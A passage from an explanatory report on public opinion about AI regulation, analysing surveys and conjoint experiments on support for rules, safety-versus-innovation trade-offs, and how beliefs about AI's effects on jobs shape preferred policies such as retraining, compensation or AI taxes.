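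Support for legal requirements was directly linked to people's view of the EU's rules, their party preference and whether they had recently come across AI in the media. By the researchers' measure, these accounted for 32.9, 13.4 and 12.3 percent of the variation in support, respectively. Believing that AI will make everyday life easier accounted for 0.0 percent, as did seeing AI as an opportunity or a risk. This agrees with the 2021 American finding that perceived benefit has little to do with support for regulation.

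The researchers then built a separate network for people who saw AI as an opportunity, or as both an opportunity and a risk. In this group, party preference no longer predicted support for legal requirements, and only people's view of the EU's rules did. Among people who saw AI as a risk, or as both, party preference still mattered.

Fear mainly affected how people judged the rules. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48 percent said the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Hopeful people were more content with the rules. Among those who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier, 53 percent called the rules appropriate and 26 percent said they were not strict enough. Among those who strongly disagreed, 43 percent called them appropriate and 39 percent said they were not strict enough. The thermostatic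 model predicts this pattern if hopeful people prefer less regulation (a lower P*).

The 32.9 percent figure makes the effect sound larger than it is, though. It appears to be a share of the variation in the model's predictions, which don't vary much because 90 percent of the sample wanted legal requirements. Support was 93 percent among people who called the EU's rules not strict enough, 92 percent among those who called them appropriate and 73 percent among those who called them too strict. Based on these figures, a person's view of the EU's rules accounts for only about 4 or 5 percent of the variation in people's actual answers.

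The 73 percent probably matters most to a lawmaker. These people would have liked weaker rules than the EU proposed, and in the thermostatic model they count as wanting less regulation, but most of them still wanted a law. If the share asking for more regulation falls after a government passes an AI law, it would be a mistake to read the fall as a call for repeal.

### Answers that cost nothing

Only 23 percent of the Germans in that survey had heard of the EU's rules, but 92 percent gave an opinion on them. Many must have judged the rules from the interviewer's question. Such answers may reflect a general wish for somebody to take care of AI and reveal little about what a person would accept in a real law.

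Americans aren't much better informed. Respondents to the Rutgers survey judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate and got 48 percent right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users averaged 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of polling, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question. They found broad support for regulating AI, but only low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would have to do it.

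If people readily support regulation because it seems to have no downside, support should fall when the question mentions one. Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fifty-nine percent chose strict regulation and 25 percent chose minimal. The 59 percent is seven points below Navigator's 66 percent, but the comparison is loose because strict regulation is a stronger demand than more regulation, and Rutgers surveyed people who had volunteered for online panels. Most people still chose strict regulation even with a mild reminder that it might slow innovation. But slower innovation is a downside for the country in general, and nobody was asked to imagine paying more or waiting longer for anything.

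The ease of answering a survey also can't explain why opinion leans so heavily toward regulation. Respondents to the Annenberg survey could say just as easily that the government has done about the right amount as that it has done too little, yet three times as many chose "too little". The majority for regulation may look firmer than it is because respondents didn't have to give anything up for it, but something else must have made them prefer regulation.

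### How to tell the explanations apart

Many of the poll results are consistent with several explanations. In the Melbourne study, 83 percent of people expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits and 70 percent thought regulation necessary, according to The New Times' *global study reveals trust of ai remains critical challenge*. At least 53 percent must therefore have believed both. These people may be both hopeful and afraid, want rules as reassurance, or think their own country has too few. They may also have agreed with both ideas just because each sounded appealing.

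An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would ask people to rate their hope and fear about AI on separate scales, then randomly assign them different texts. Some would read only about AI's benefits. If hope mainly affects use, they should become keener to use AI but no less keen on rules. Others would read an accurate account of existing rules. If the thermostatic model is right, those who learn that the rules are stricter than they had thought should ask for more regulation less often, and the most hopeful among them should be the first to stop asking.

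To test whether rules make people more willing to use AI, researchers would have to observe behaviour. They could offer everyone the same medical chatbot, tell a random half that it had passed a legally required test, and compare how many people in each half use it. To test whether people support a specific rule only because agreeing requires no sacrifice, researchers could ask if they would still support it if it meant a higher subscription fee or a year's wait for a new system, then increase the fee or the wait until support collapses.

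The European Parliament's approval of the AI Act in 2024 also makes a natural test possible. If pollsters asked Germans the 2023 questions again, the thermostatic model predicts that fewer would call the rules too weak. But AI has become far more capable since 2023, and Germans may want stricter rules than they did then. The law could reduce demand for regulation while fear of AI increased it, leaving German opinion apparently unchanged. To separate the two effects, pollsters would have to ask the same questions, before and after the Act, in a country that passed no such law.

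## What people choose when rules have a price

AI safety has broad support when pollsters ask about it alone. Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 86 percent of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. But people also value things that strict rules might slow down. In the AP-NORC survey, close to half of adults called it highly important for the government to compete with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent think it extremely or very important that the US lead the world in AI. The same person can give all these answers, so a lawmaker can't learn from them which of these goals that person would give up.

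A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two defensible policies. It also avoids a known flaw of agree-or-disagree questions, which is that many people agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, as Stone (2026) explains in *The UK AI Compass*. But it counts someone who leans slightly towards safety the same as someone who would march for it.

### Nine choices between imaginary rules

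The best evidence comes from a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. Participants chose between proposals whose features varied at random. The survey company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about AI's possible benefits and harms in that field, such as higher productivity and lost jobs. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. People chose the proposal they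 preferred in each pair, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

A computer drew each proposal's features at random, so proposals with the safety goal and those with the innovation goal were otherwise alike on average. If people chose the safety proposals more often, it was because of the goal.

Lundgren and Tallberg report their results as marginal means. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose, averaged over all the other features:

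MM(safety) = E[chosen | the purpose is safety]

People always picked one proposal out of two, so if nobody cared about a proposal's purpose, they would pick proposals with each purpose 50 percent of the time. They picked proposals meant to promote safety about 56 percent of the time and those meant to promote innovation about 44 percent of the time (the marginal means), a gap of 12 percentage points.

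The gap understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same goal. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the software never paired a proposal with its exact copy. Any proposal could therefore appear beside seven others, and three of those seven shared its goal. In these pairs, which were about 43 percent of the total, one safety proposal won and the other lost, so they average 50 percent whatever people think. The whole gap comes from the remaining four-sevenths. If p is the percentage who chose safety there, then

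3/7 × 50 + 4/7 × p = 56.3

and p is about 61. When people really had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety by roughly 61 to 39.

That is a clear but fairly moderate preference. The safety goal had only about twice the effect of being listed first. People picked the first proposal 56 percent of the time, but the order was random, so this doesn't distort the results.

The differences between proposals look much milder when people rate them than when they have to choose. People rated safety proposals only about 0.2 points higher than innovation proposals on the 7-point scale. Based on the published regression, the least popular combination (innovation, written by firms, national) would score about 4.5 and the most popular (safety, written by government, international) about 4.8. Both are above the neutral 4, so a pollster who asked only for ratings could correctly report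 that people support all eight combinations.

People cared much less about who regulates and at what level. Government led technology firms by about 3 points, and international rules led national ones by about 3. When proposals differed on one of these features, the preferred option would therefore win by only 52 or 53 to 47 or 48. These preferences varied a little by field. People had no clear preference between government and firms in the workplace, but government led by 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare. International rules had their largest lead, 5 points, in warfare, where one country's rules do the least good on their own. The lead for safety was between 12 and 14 points in all three fields.

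### Where safety wins, and with whom

The seven countries differ so much that the 12-point average describes few of them well. The table shows people's average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. It then shows the lead, in points, of safety over innovation, government over firms, and international over national rules. A minus sign means the second option led, and an asterisk marks a lead small enough to be due to chance.

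| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Safety lead | Government lead | International lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.8 | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 5.6 | 1* | 10 | −4 |

By the same arithmetic as before, the UK lead works out to a choice of about 69 to 31 for safety, compared with 65 to 35 in the US and 51 to 49 in China.

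Chinese respondents agreed more than anyone else that AI requires regulation, but they had the weakest preference for regulation that puts safety first. They cared more about who would be in charge, and wanted it to be their own government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth. Some of the Chinese support for regulation may also reflect how people answer surveys. Respondents there rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and people in an autocracy may hesitate to say in a survey that they would rather leave things to companies.

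The Indian figures are the least reliable. Dynata's panel there had so few people with little schooling that the researchers had to give some of them the weight of 17 people each, and fewer than half of the Indian respondents passed an attention check. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China.

Brazilians slightly preferred firms to government. Lundgren and Tallberg link this to earlier research in which people turned to other organisations when the state seemed poorly equipped to govern a complicated technology.

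The zero result for Americans on international rules probably comes from two groups whose opposing preferences cancel out. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 percent said the US should coordinate with other countries on AI and 49 percent said it should act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elite's margin in favor of safety was 8.5 points smaller, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. If this holds up, the people most likely to draft AI laws are less inclined to put safety first than the people who will live under them. But the researchers mention no adjustment for country.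 Nearly half of the Indian sample and a third of the Chinese had high incomes, compared with about 13 percent of the American, British and German samples. The elite group may therefore include many Indian and Chinese respondents, which would by itself make it less favorable to safety, and the Chinese respondents would add to its preference for government.

Their regression on general support, measured by how strongly a person agrees that AI requires regulation, does adjust for country. High education adds about 0.7 points on the 7-point scale compared with low education, high income adds 0.6, and being 65 or over adds 0.6 compared with being under 35. Seeing AI as a risk adds 0.6 compared with seeing it as an opportunity. Left-right ideology and trust in government make no clear difference. Together, the factors account for 15 percent of the variation.

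People who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation least, 0.2 points below those who saw an opportunity. Many of them were more likely indifferent or unsure than torn between hope and fear, because torn people would have at least as much reason to want rules as the optimists do. The experiment asked about opportunity and risk on a single scale, so it can't show how people with both strong hopes and strong fears chose.

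### Naming the loss

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between goals but never told them that safer AI would mean slower innovation. A respondent could reasonably assume that companies would keep innovating under either proposal. Some American pollsters have tried stating the tradeoff explicitly.

Fathom asked everyone in its early 2026 survey three kinds of question. First, people rated twenty principles, and 90 percent called child safety very important. Then the pollsters added drawbacks to the principles, and support barely changed: 86 percent still supported verification "even if it slows innovation", and 87 percent supported accountability for harms even if it exposed companies to liability. Finally, people had to choose between principles. They then split even over child safety, between requiring verification before a product's launch and allowing a faster release with monitoring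 afterwards, according to Fathom's summary.

An "even if" clause probably makes so little difference because people give up nothing by rating something as highly important. The either/or questions made them give up one of the options. Eighty-three percent supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) until the risks are better understood. When asked to choose between coordinating its development internationally and keeping full American control, 49 percent chose coordination and 41 percent chose American control.

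Falling behind China is the drawback of AI rules that American politicians mention most. In Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, the polling company Change Research reports its own April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead, though Swartz doesn't give the percentage. More Republicans wanted the rules than opposed them. In another Change Research survey a year earlier, most voters preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

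A September poll for Politico had a different result. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were divided over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters in particular valued staying ahead. The two questions concern different policies, because a company can follow stricter rules without slowing down. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may also have led his voters to oppose one.

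How much people value America's lead in AI also depends on whether they think it has one. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the US was, and a third weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead may not see "falling behind" as a loss, or may see it as another reason to hurry.

Reminding people of the race with China changes some minds. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, respondents were asked to consider the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. Afterwards, 33 percent favoured letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points from their first answers, though 50 percent still preferred limits.

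Sponsors' interests matter in this field, but they differ. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, commissioned a poll in which guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American technological leadership over China (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The poll measured the popularity of each separately, so it doesn't show what people would pick if they had to choose between them. The AI company Anthropic, whose interests are rather different from the artists', found in its own survey that 44 percent of Americans ranked putting safety before growth among the best ways to make AI benefit humanity.

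### The other option on the list

Support for a rule also depends on the alternative the pollster offers. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, respondents chose the ban by 63 to 17.

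The ban won 63 percent of these voters when the alternative was nothing and 21 percent when it was standards, so at least 42 percent chose the ban only when standards were not available. A campaigner for a moratorium could truthfully report that voters prefer a ban to nothing by more than three to one, but would greatly overestimate how many of them want one. Support for banning a local data centre also fell, from 57 percent when it would be built without AI-specific rules to 38 percent when it would come with safeguards.

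More than a third of Americans say they feel both hope and fear about AI. Mandatory standards are an easy choice for them, because they keep the technology and get protection from it. The institute's wording made that choice even easier. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, the no-regulation option left all responsibility with users, and neither mentioned a cost to the voter.

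Opinion about who should set the rules seems less firm. Voters surveyed by the institute preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. But when the survey company Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43 percent said the companies, 28 percent the government and 26 percent an independent third party. The results don't quite contradict each other, because a person can want companies to be responsible for the safety of their products and the government to write the standards. Still, they suggest that the small American lead for government in the seven-country experiment is closer to actual opinion than the institute's 38-point margin.

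### Six British trade-offs

Stone runs Diffusion, a research organisation, and the Minderoo Foundation paid for his study. YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults in December 2025, asking them to choose one statement from each of six pairs. The table paraphrases each pair and gives the more protective statement's lead in percentage points.

| Subject | Protective statement | Permissive statement | Protective lead |
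|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Government should be able to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems | Britain should trust leading companies to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy doesn't slow innovation | 68 |
| American AI | Relying on American technology makes the UK too dependent on foreign powers | Relying on American AI keeps the UK at the cutting edge | 53 |
| Copyright | Companies should need creators' permission, and pay them, to train AI on their work | Lawful access to such material keeps the UK competitive | 53 |
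| Children | Children and teenagers should face tighter limits on AI tools, or a ban | They should be able to use the tools despite some risks, to prepare for a digital world | 44 |
| Digital identity | A national digital ID would give officials and companies too much power to track people | Government should make it easier to prove identity online, so that services are simpler to use | 16 |
| Health records | The National Health Service (NHS) should not share even anonymised records with private companies to train AI | The NHS should be able to share anonymised data with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments | 7 |

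Stone asked how strongly people held each view, which forced-choice questions usually leave out. On oversight, 78 percent preferred the protective statement, and 44 percent of all respondents strongly preferred it.

He writes that people "pick safety every time", which is fair for the first four subjects but not for health records, where the split was only about 48 to 41. Safety leads by a wide margin where the permissive option offers a benefit to the country, such as competitiveness, or depends on trust in technology companies, which few people have. The lead shrinks where that option offers something people might use themselves, either simpler access to public services or a new treatment. Healthcare is also one of only five areas, out of the eighteen that Stone asked about, where more people expected AI to do good than harm, so on health records people had to weigh something they hope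 for against something they fear.

The wording explains part of this, though. "Trusted researchers" sounds more favorable than "leading AI companies", and answers to the oversight question might be much more evenly split if the permissive option promised earlier cancer drugs instead of less bureaucracy. Nobody has asked the same people that version, which would better measure how much they value oversight.

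### Would people pay?

Even in a forced choice, respondents lose nothing by picking safety. Slower innovation might delay a drug by two years, but respondents can't know which drug or whether they will need it, so they may give the delay no weight. Respondents in Fathom's survey were most willing to accept costs that fall on somebody else, such as a company's legal bills. If this objection is right, the majority who favor strict rules have not yet felt the drawbacks of those rules.

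Lundgren and Tallberg reply that imaginary proposals let them vary one feature at a time and keep people from reacting to a particular bill or to the politician behind it. They also described concrete benefits of AI before each set of choices, so that "innovation" would not sound emptier than "safety". Careless answering doesn't explain the result. About 61 percent of respondents passed a hard attention check, a question that looked like one about news habits but included an instruction to tick only radio and TikTok. Their preferences were slightly stronger than everyone else's. The preference for safety also did not change reliably between the first set of choices and the last.

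A forced choice also removes one kind of error. If people tend to say yes to everything in surveys, they inflate support for both proposals in a pair, and the inflation cancels out. But the objection is that people underrate the cost of safety in particular, and a forced choice would not remove that error.

Lundgren and Tallberg also cite a 2015 study in which Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared survey experiments with real Swiss votes on foreign residents' applications for citizenship. Paired choices like the ones here came closest to how people had voted. This is good evidence that people choose in surveys much as they do at the ballot box. But the Swiss voters, like the survey respondents, gave up nothing by voting as they did, so the study doesn't show how people choose when a rule would raise their own costs or take away an app they use.

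The objection weakens some results more than others. American voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8, and almost half of that majority would have to switch sides to produce a tie. In the experiment, which split 61 to 39, fewer than one in five of the majority would have to switch, and in the British split on health records, about one in fourteen.

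## Restrict, compensate or help people adapt

People who all tell a pollster that the government should do something about AI can want very different laws. Suppose a phone company replaces half its customer service staff with AI. One voter might want to restrict the technology by taxing or limiting such replacements, so that the staff keep their jobs. Another might let the company go ahead but compensate the staff with generous unemployment pay. A third might want to help them adapt by paying to train them for other work.

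They may disagree because of their general politics, but also because they expect different things from AI. Training the staff seems sensible to someone who thinks AI will make workers better at their jobs, but a waste of money to someone who thinks AI will soon do the jobs the staff are training for.

### Theories of who wins and who loses

Political scientists call such expectations causal beliefs, meaning people's theories of how AI affects the economy and who gains or loses from it. The idea comes from research on trade, which found that people who associate free trade with lower prices are less protectionist, whatever their own economic position.

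*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI. In November 2023, YouGov surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians. Respondents watched a short, neutral video about ChatGPT and read about a company that was adopting this kind of AI. They then predicted how this would affect the company's profits and the demand for its products, as well as the products' quality and price. They were also asked whether AI would make the workers better at their jobs or replace them, and what would happen to wages, hiring and inequality between people in the same occupation. They could answer "don't know."

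On average, people expected the company to do well and its workers to do badly. They thought profits would rise and products would improve but prices would not fall, and few expected higher wages or more hiring. The researchers used latent class analysis to sort the 5,027 people with complete answers into four belief types.

| Belief type | Share | What they expect from AI | More common among |
|---|---|---|---|
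| Substituters | 37.5% | Firms profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, cuts wages and hiring, worsens products and raises prices | Women, middle-aged, white and rural people, Canadians |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI improves workers' skills, products and profits, but prices rise and hiring falls | Men, younger, university-educated, Black and urban people |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know | Older women with little education and low incomes |
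| Skeptics | 12% | Little change in anything | No very distinct group |

The Uncertains' label describes them well, but the Skeptics are harder to interpret. Their group would include both people who have thought about AI and concluded that it will change little, and indifferent people who tick "no change" eight times to finish the survey.

The shares are approximate, because YouGov recruited people from an opt-in panel and the researchers did not weight the answers. They are also three years old, but the division by education persists. *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (NationofChange, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey in which nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help them with their work, compared with about a fifth of those with a high school education or less.

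### What each group wants from government

Borwein and colleagues also let people choose up to three policies from a list of ten. Two would help workers adapt, through reskilling programmes or more spending on education and training. Two would compensate workers, through higher social spending (such as unemployment benefits) or a basic income. The other six were meant to prevent job losses by regulating AI, taxing automation and AI, subsidising companies to protect jobs, restricting trade, reducing high-skilled immigration, or reducing low-skilled immigration.

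Regulating AI and reskilling workers had the most support across the four groups. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing AI, regulating it and cutting immigration, especially low-skilled immigration. Complementers were more likely to choose education and reskilling. They were also more likely to want trade restrictions, which doesn't fit this pattern.

The limit of three choices makes the groups look further apart than they are. A Substituter who picked an AI tax, regulation and lower immigration had no choice left for retraining, even if she liked it. In the same survey, respondents also rated their support for several policies from 1 to 5, and *The Coming AI Backlash*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, reports the results. Retraining averaged about 4, followed by regulation and social spending. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2,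 both above the midpoint. Most people seem to find most of these policies acceptable and to disagree mainly about which should come first.

In the essay's own figures, Republicans rated immigration restrictions 4.0, above retraining, which contradicts its claim that people in every party ranked retraining highest. Worry about AI may increase support for immigration restrictions because, as the political scientist Nicole Wu argues in *Misattributed blame*, people often can't identify the source of their economic anxieties. In a 2016 American election survey, she found that workers at higher risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour immigration restrictions, even after accounting for the usual explanations of those views. Borwein and colleagues suggest more simply that Substituters may see newcomers as competitors for a shrinking number of jobs. On either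 explanation, fear of AI can produce political demand for laws that have nothing to do with AI.

Even retraining, the most popular policy, means different things to different people. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro asks whether retraining should teach people to use AI or prepare them for work that AI affects less. A Complementer can support both. For a Substituter, learning to use the software that will replace her is probably not worthwhile.

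None of this proves that beliefs about AI cause policy preferences. Someone who already wanted less immigration may be inclined to see AI as another threat to jobs. The beliefs also don't determine which party people support. American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020, while Canadian Substituters were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democrats in 2021.

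### Politicians and their constituents

Elected officials seem to be more hopeful than their constituents about how AI will affect workers. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, using parallel surveys and the same method of sorting people into types. Politicians most often saw AI as complementing workers and favoured long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to see AI as a substitute for workers, and they preferred protection against short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the main differences in the makeup of the two groups.

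Politicians were more skeptical of AI's economic benefits in communities where earlier automation had been widespread. This may be because they had seen what happened to workers when factories automated. If so, the gap between politicians and the public could narrow as job losses from AI become more visible.

A local official could think AI will help city workers and still expect it to do harm in other ways. In surveys of American local officials in 2022 and 2023, 83 percent agreed that AI would increase surveillance over the coming decades and 69 percent that it would increase misinformation, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*.

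The gap matters because long-term policies require trust. A worker who loses her job in March can't pay her rent with a training programme that opens the following year, and she may doubt that it will ever open. *The Coming AI Backlash* explains why such promises often fail. Before a new technology spreads, the people who expect to gain from it have good reason to promise help to the losers, whose support they need. Once it has spread, they no longer need that support, and the help is easy to cut. A Substituter who prefers a tax on AI to a promise of retraining may therefore understand retraining but not believe the promise.

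Politicians have some reason to keep it, though. The same essay cites Yotam Margalit's finding that during George W. Bush's presidency the governing party did better in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining.

### Lost jobs and lower prices

A technology that eliminates some people's jobs may also make goods cheaper for everyone. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, used a conjoint experiment to study how people weigh the two effects. They wrote 81 scenarios in which a company either adopted AI or moved work abroad, with varying effects on jobs and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25 percent. Each person judged four randomly chosen scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring.

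In every scenario, people responded at least as strongly to changes in prices as to changes in employment. They also preferred AI to offshoring, and the preference was strongest among Democrats. But support for AI fell when it eliminated jobs (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024, *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*).

The result on prices depends on how large the changes were. Half off a smartphone is a very large discount, and people might care far less about 5 percent off. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes that cheaper goods will make AI popular, because people of the two largest belief types don't expect AI to lower prices. Companies would have to cut prices noticeably before most voters counted cheaper goods as a benefit of AI.

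People may prefer AI to offshoring and still expect the government to step in when AI eliminates jobs. *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,500 Americans, who were more likely to think politicians should prevent layoffs caused by offshoring or automation than those caused by an ordinary bankruptcy.

According to *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026), the globalization experiment, the four belief types and the ratings in the *Foreign Affairs* essay all come from the same November 2023 survey. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between three separate surveys would be.

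### Promote AI, protect workers, or both

In a separate experiment, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested whether changing what people hear about AI changes what they want done about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) reports their survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Before the experiment, only 24 percent of the control group knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, and 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

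The researchers then gave most people one of three statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. The control group read no statement.

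In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement raised or lowered these shares.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
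| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

The statements had less influence on which policies people wanted. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from nine, including a higher minimum wage, stronger regulation, training and a tax on firms that use robots. All three statements, including the one saying AI would create jobs, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. The statements had clearer effects on support for the policies closest to the technology. People who read the pessimistic statement supported a robot tax more than those who read the optimistic one. Both the optimistic and the balanced statement raised support for innovation tax credits by over three points.

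This experiment is a useful check on the Canadian and American survey. If causal beliefs strongly shaped policy preferences, a speech about job losses should have increased support for protecting workers much more than a speech about new jobs. It did so for robot taxes but not for redistribution. Beliefs about AI may mostly affect whether people want to tax or subsidise it, while their views on the welfare state come from elsewhere. Or three paragraphs from an invented politician may have been too weak to change anyone's beliefs about how the economy works. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they could no longer detect any effect on policy preferences.

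Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to act, and that this helps explain why parties have said so little about it. Their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention the most and neither reduced nor increased willingness to sign, so the results give politicians little reason to avoid campaigning on job losses.

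By contrast, in experiments by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, people who came to see AI as replacing labour became less politically engaged and less satisfied that their democracy was legitimate, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026). The two results may differ because saying yes to an online petition takes very little engagement.

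### What people with mixed beliefs choose

People who expect both good and bad effects from AI seem to prefer policies that keep the technology and help the people it harms. The Complementers are the best example. Northeastern University describes them as expecting new jobs and lower prices, but their answers were less optimistic. They tended to think AI would make workers more skilled and companies less likely to hire. Training is a reasonable response, because skills become more valuable when people compete for fewer openings.

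The petition results were similar. In the control group, 17 percent were willing to sign the pessimistic petition, 16 percent the balanced one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample, or roughly 340 people, went on to sign on the website. Of their signatures, 52 percent were for the balanced petition, which promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, far more than for either promise alone.

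Some of them may have chosen it because it was the safest to sign. In the follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition more with political correctness, and less with anger and fear, than the other two. It also left open what should happen when promoting AI and protecting workers conflict, so a person can sign it without deciding whether the phone company should be allowed to replace its staff.

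The balanced statement also made people more likely to want intervention and less likely to say they would sign anything. This is consistent with ambivalence, since people who see both sides may want a response but find it harder to commit to one. But the reluctance to sign may instead reflect uncertainty. The statement also told people that the future was uncertain, and the drop in willingness to sign after reading the statements came mainly from people who had no clear view of AI's effects beforehand.

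Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that in 2026, US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar suggested taxing the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes for affected workers. The policy seems designed for people with mixed beliefs about AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists related ideas, such as a public wealth fund that would give people a share of the money AI makes.

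A tax on AI could attract both Substituters and Complementers, but they would want different rates. A tax meant to stop companies from replacing people works best when it is so high that companies don't use AI and it raises almost nothing, whereas a tax meant to fund retraining raises money only if companies keep using AI. A bill that doesn't state a rate can attract both groups, but they will disagree once the rate has to be set.

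### An ambivalent person and a divided public

A country can be divided about AI because individuals have mixed feelings or because people feel differently from each other. Imagine two towns of 100 people each. In Ashford, 50 people are both excited and nervous about AI, and the other 50 are neither. In Barton, 50 people are only excited and 50 are only nervous. A poll would find 50 percent excited and 50 percent nervous in both towns, almost exactly the Ipsos averages for 32 countries.

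Ashford and Barton would probably have very different politics. Suppose each town votes on whether to let the local hospital replace its receptionists with AI, as long as it retrains them. In Ashford, the 50 people with mixed feelings get much of what they want and the other 50 don't mind, so the proposal passes without much of a campaign. A politician there who called AI a menace or a miracle would alienate the people with mixed feelings. In Barton, the excited half may resent the cost of retraining, while the nervous half may want to keep the receptionists, so politicians can win votes by taking a side.

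Opinion in Ashford would also be easier to shift, because a layoff or a medical breakthrough could tip many people with mixed feelings at once. Opinion in Barton might stay at 50–50 for years while people on each side grew angrier.

The survey evidence doesn't clearly put the United States or Canada in either position. Substituters and Complementers together make up 71 percent of the sample, and they disagree about whether AI replaces workers, a division like Barton's. But latent class analysis always sorts people into groups, so finding groups doesn't prove that people belong to opposing camps. Complementers also have mixed expectations, and the two groups share their most popular policies. In the three-country experiment, the optimistic statement mostly affected pessimists, and the pessimistic one mostly affected optimists. That looks more like Ashford, since people in firm camps would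 probably resist the other side's arguments.

The 17 percent who answered "don't know" could change the balance. Magistro plans to track how beliefs change by surveying 2,000 Americans four times over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. If the Uncertains mostly become Substituters or cheerful Complementers, the public will be more divided. If they come to expect both gains and losses, it will be more ambivalent, and a law that combines AI with protection for workers will have more potential supporters. Counting the people in each type won't be enough to show which has happened, because a Complementer can be either cheerful or torn. The project would also have to count the gains and losses each respondent expects.

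## Whether messages move people with mixed views

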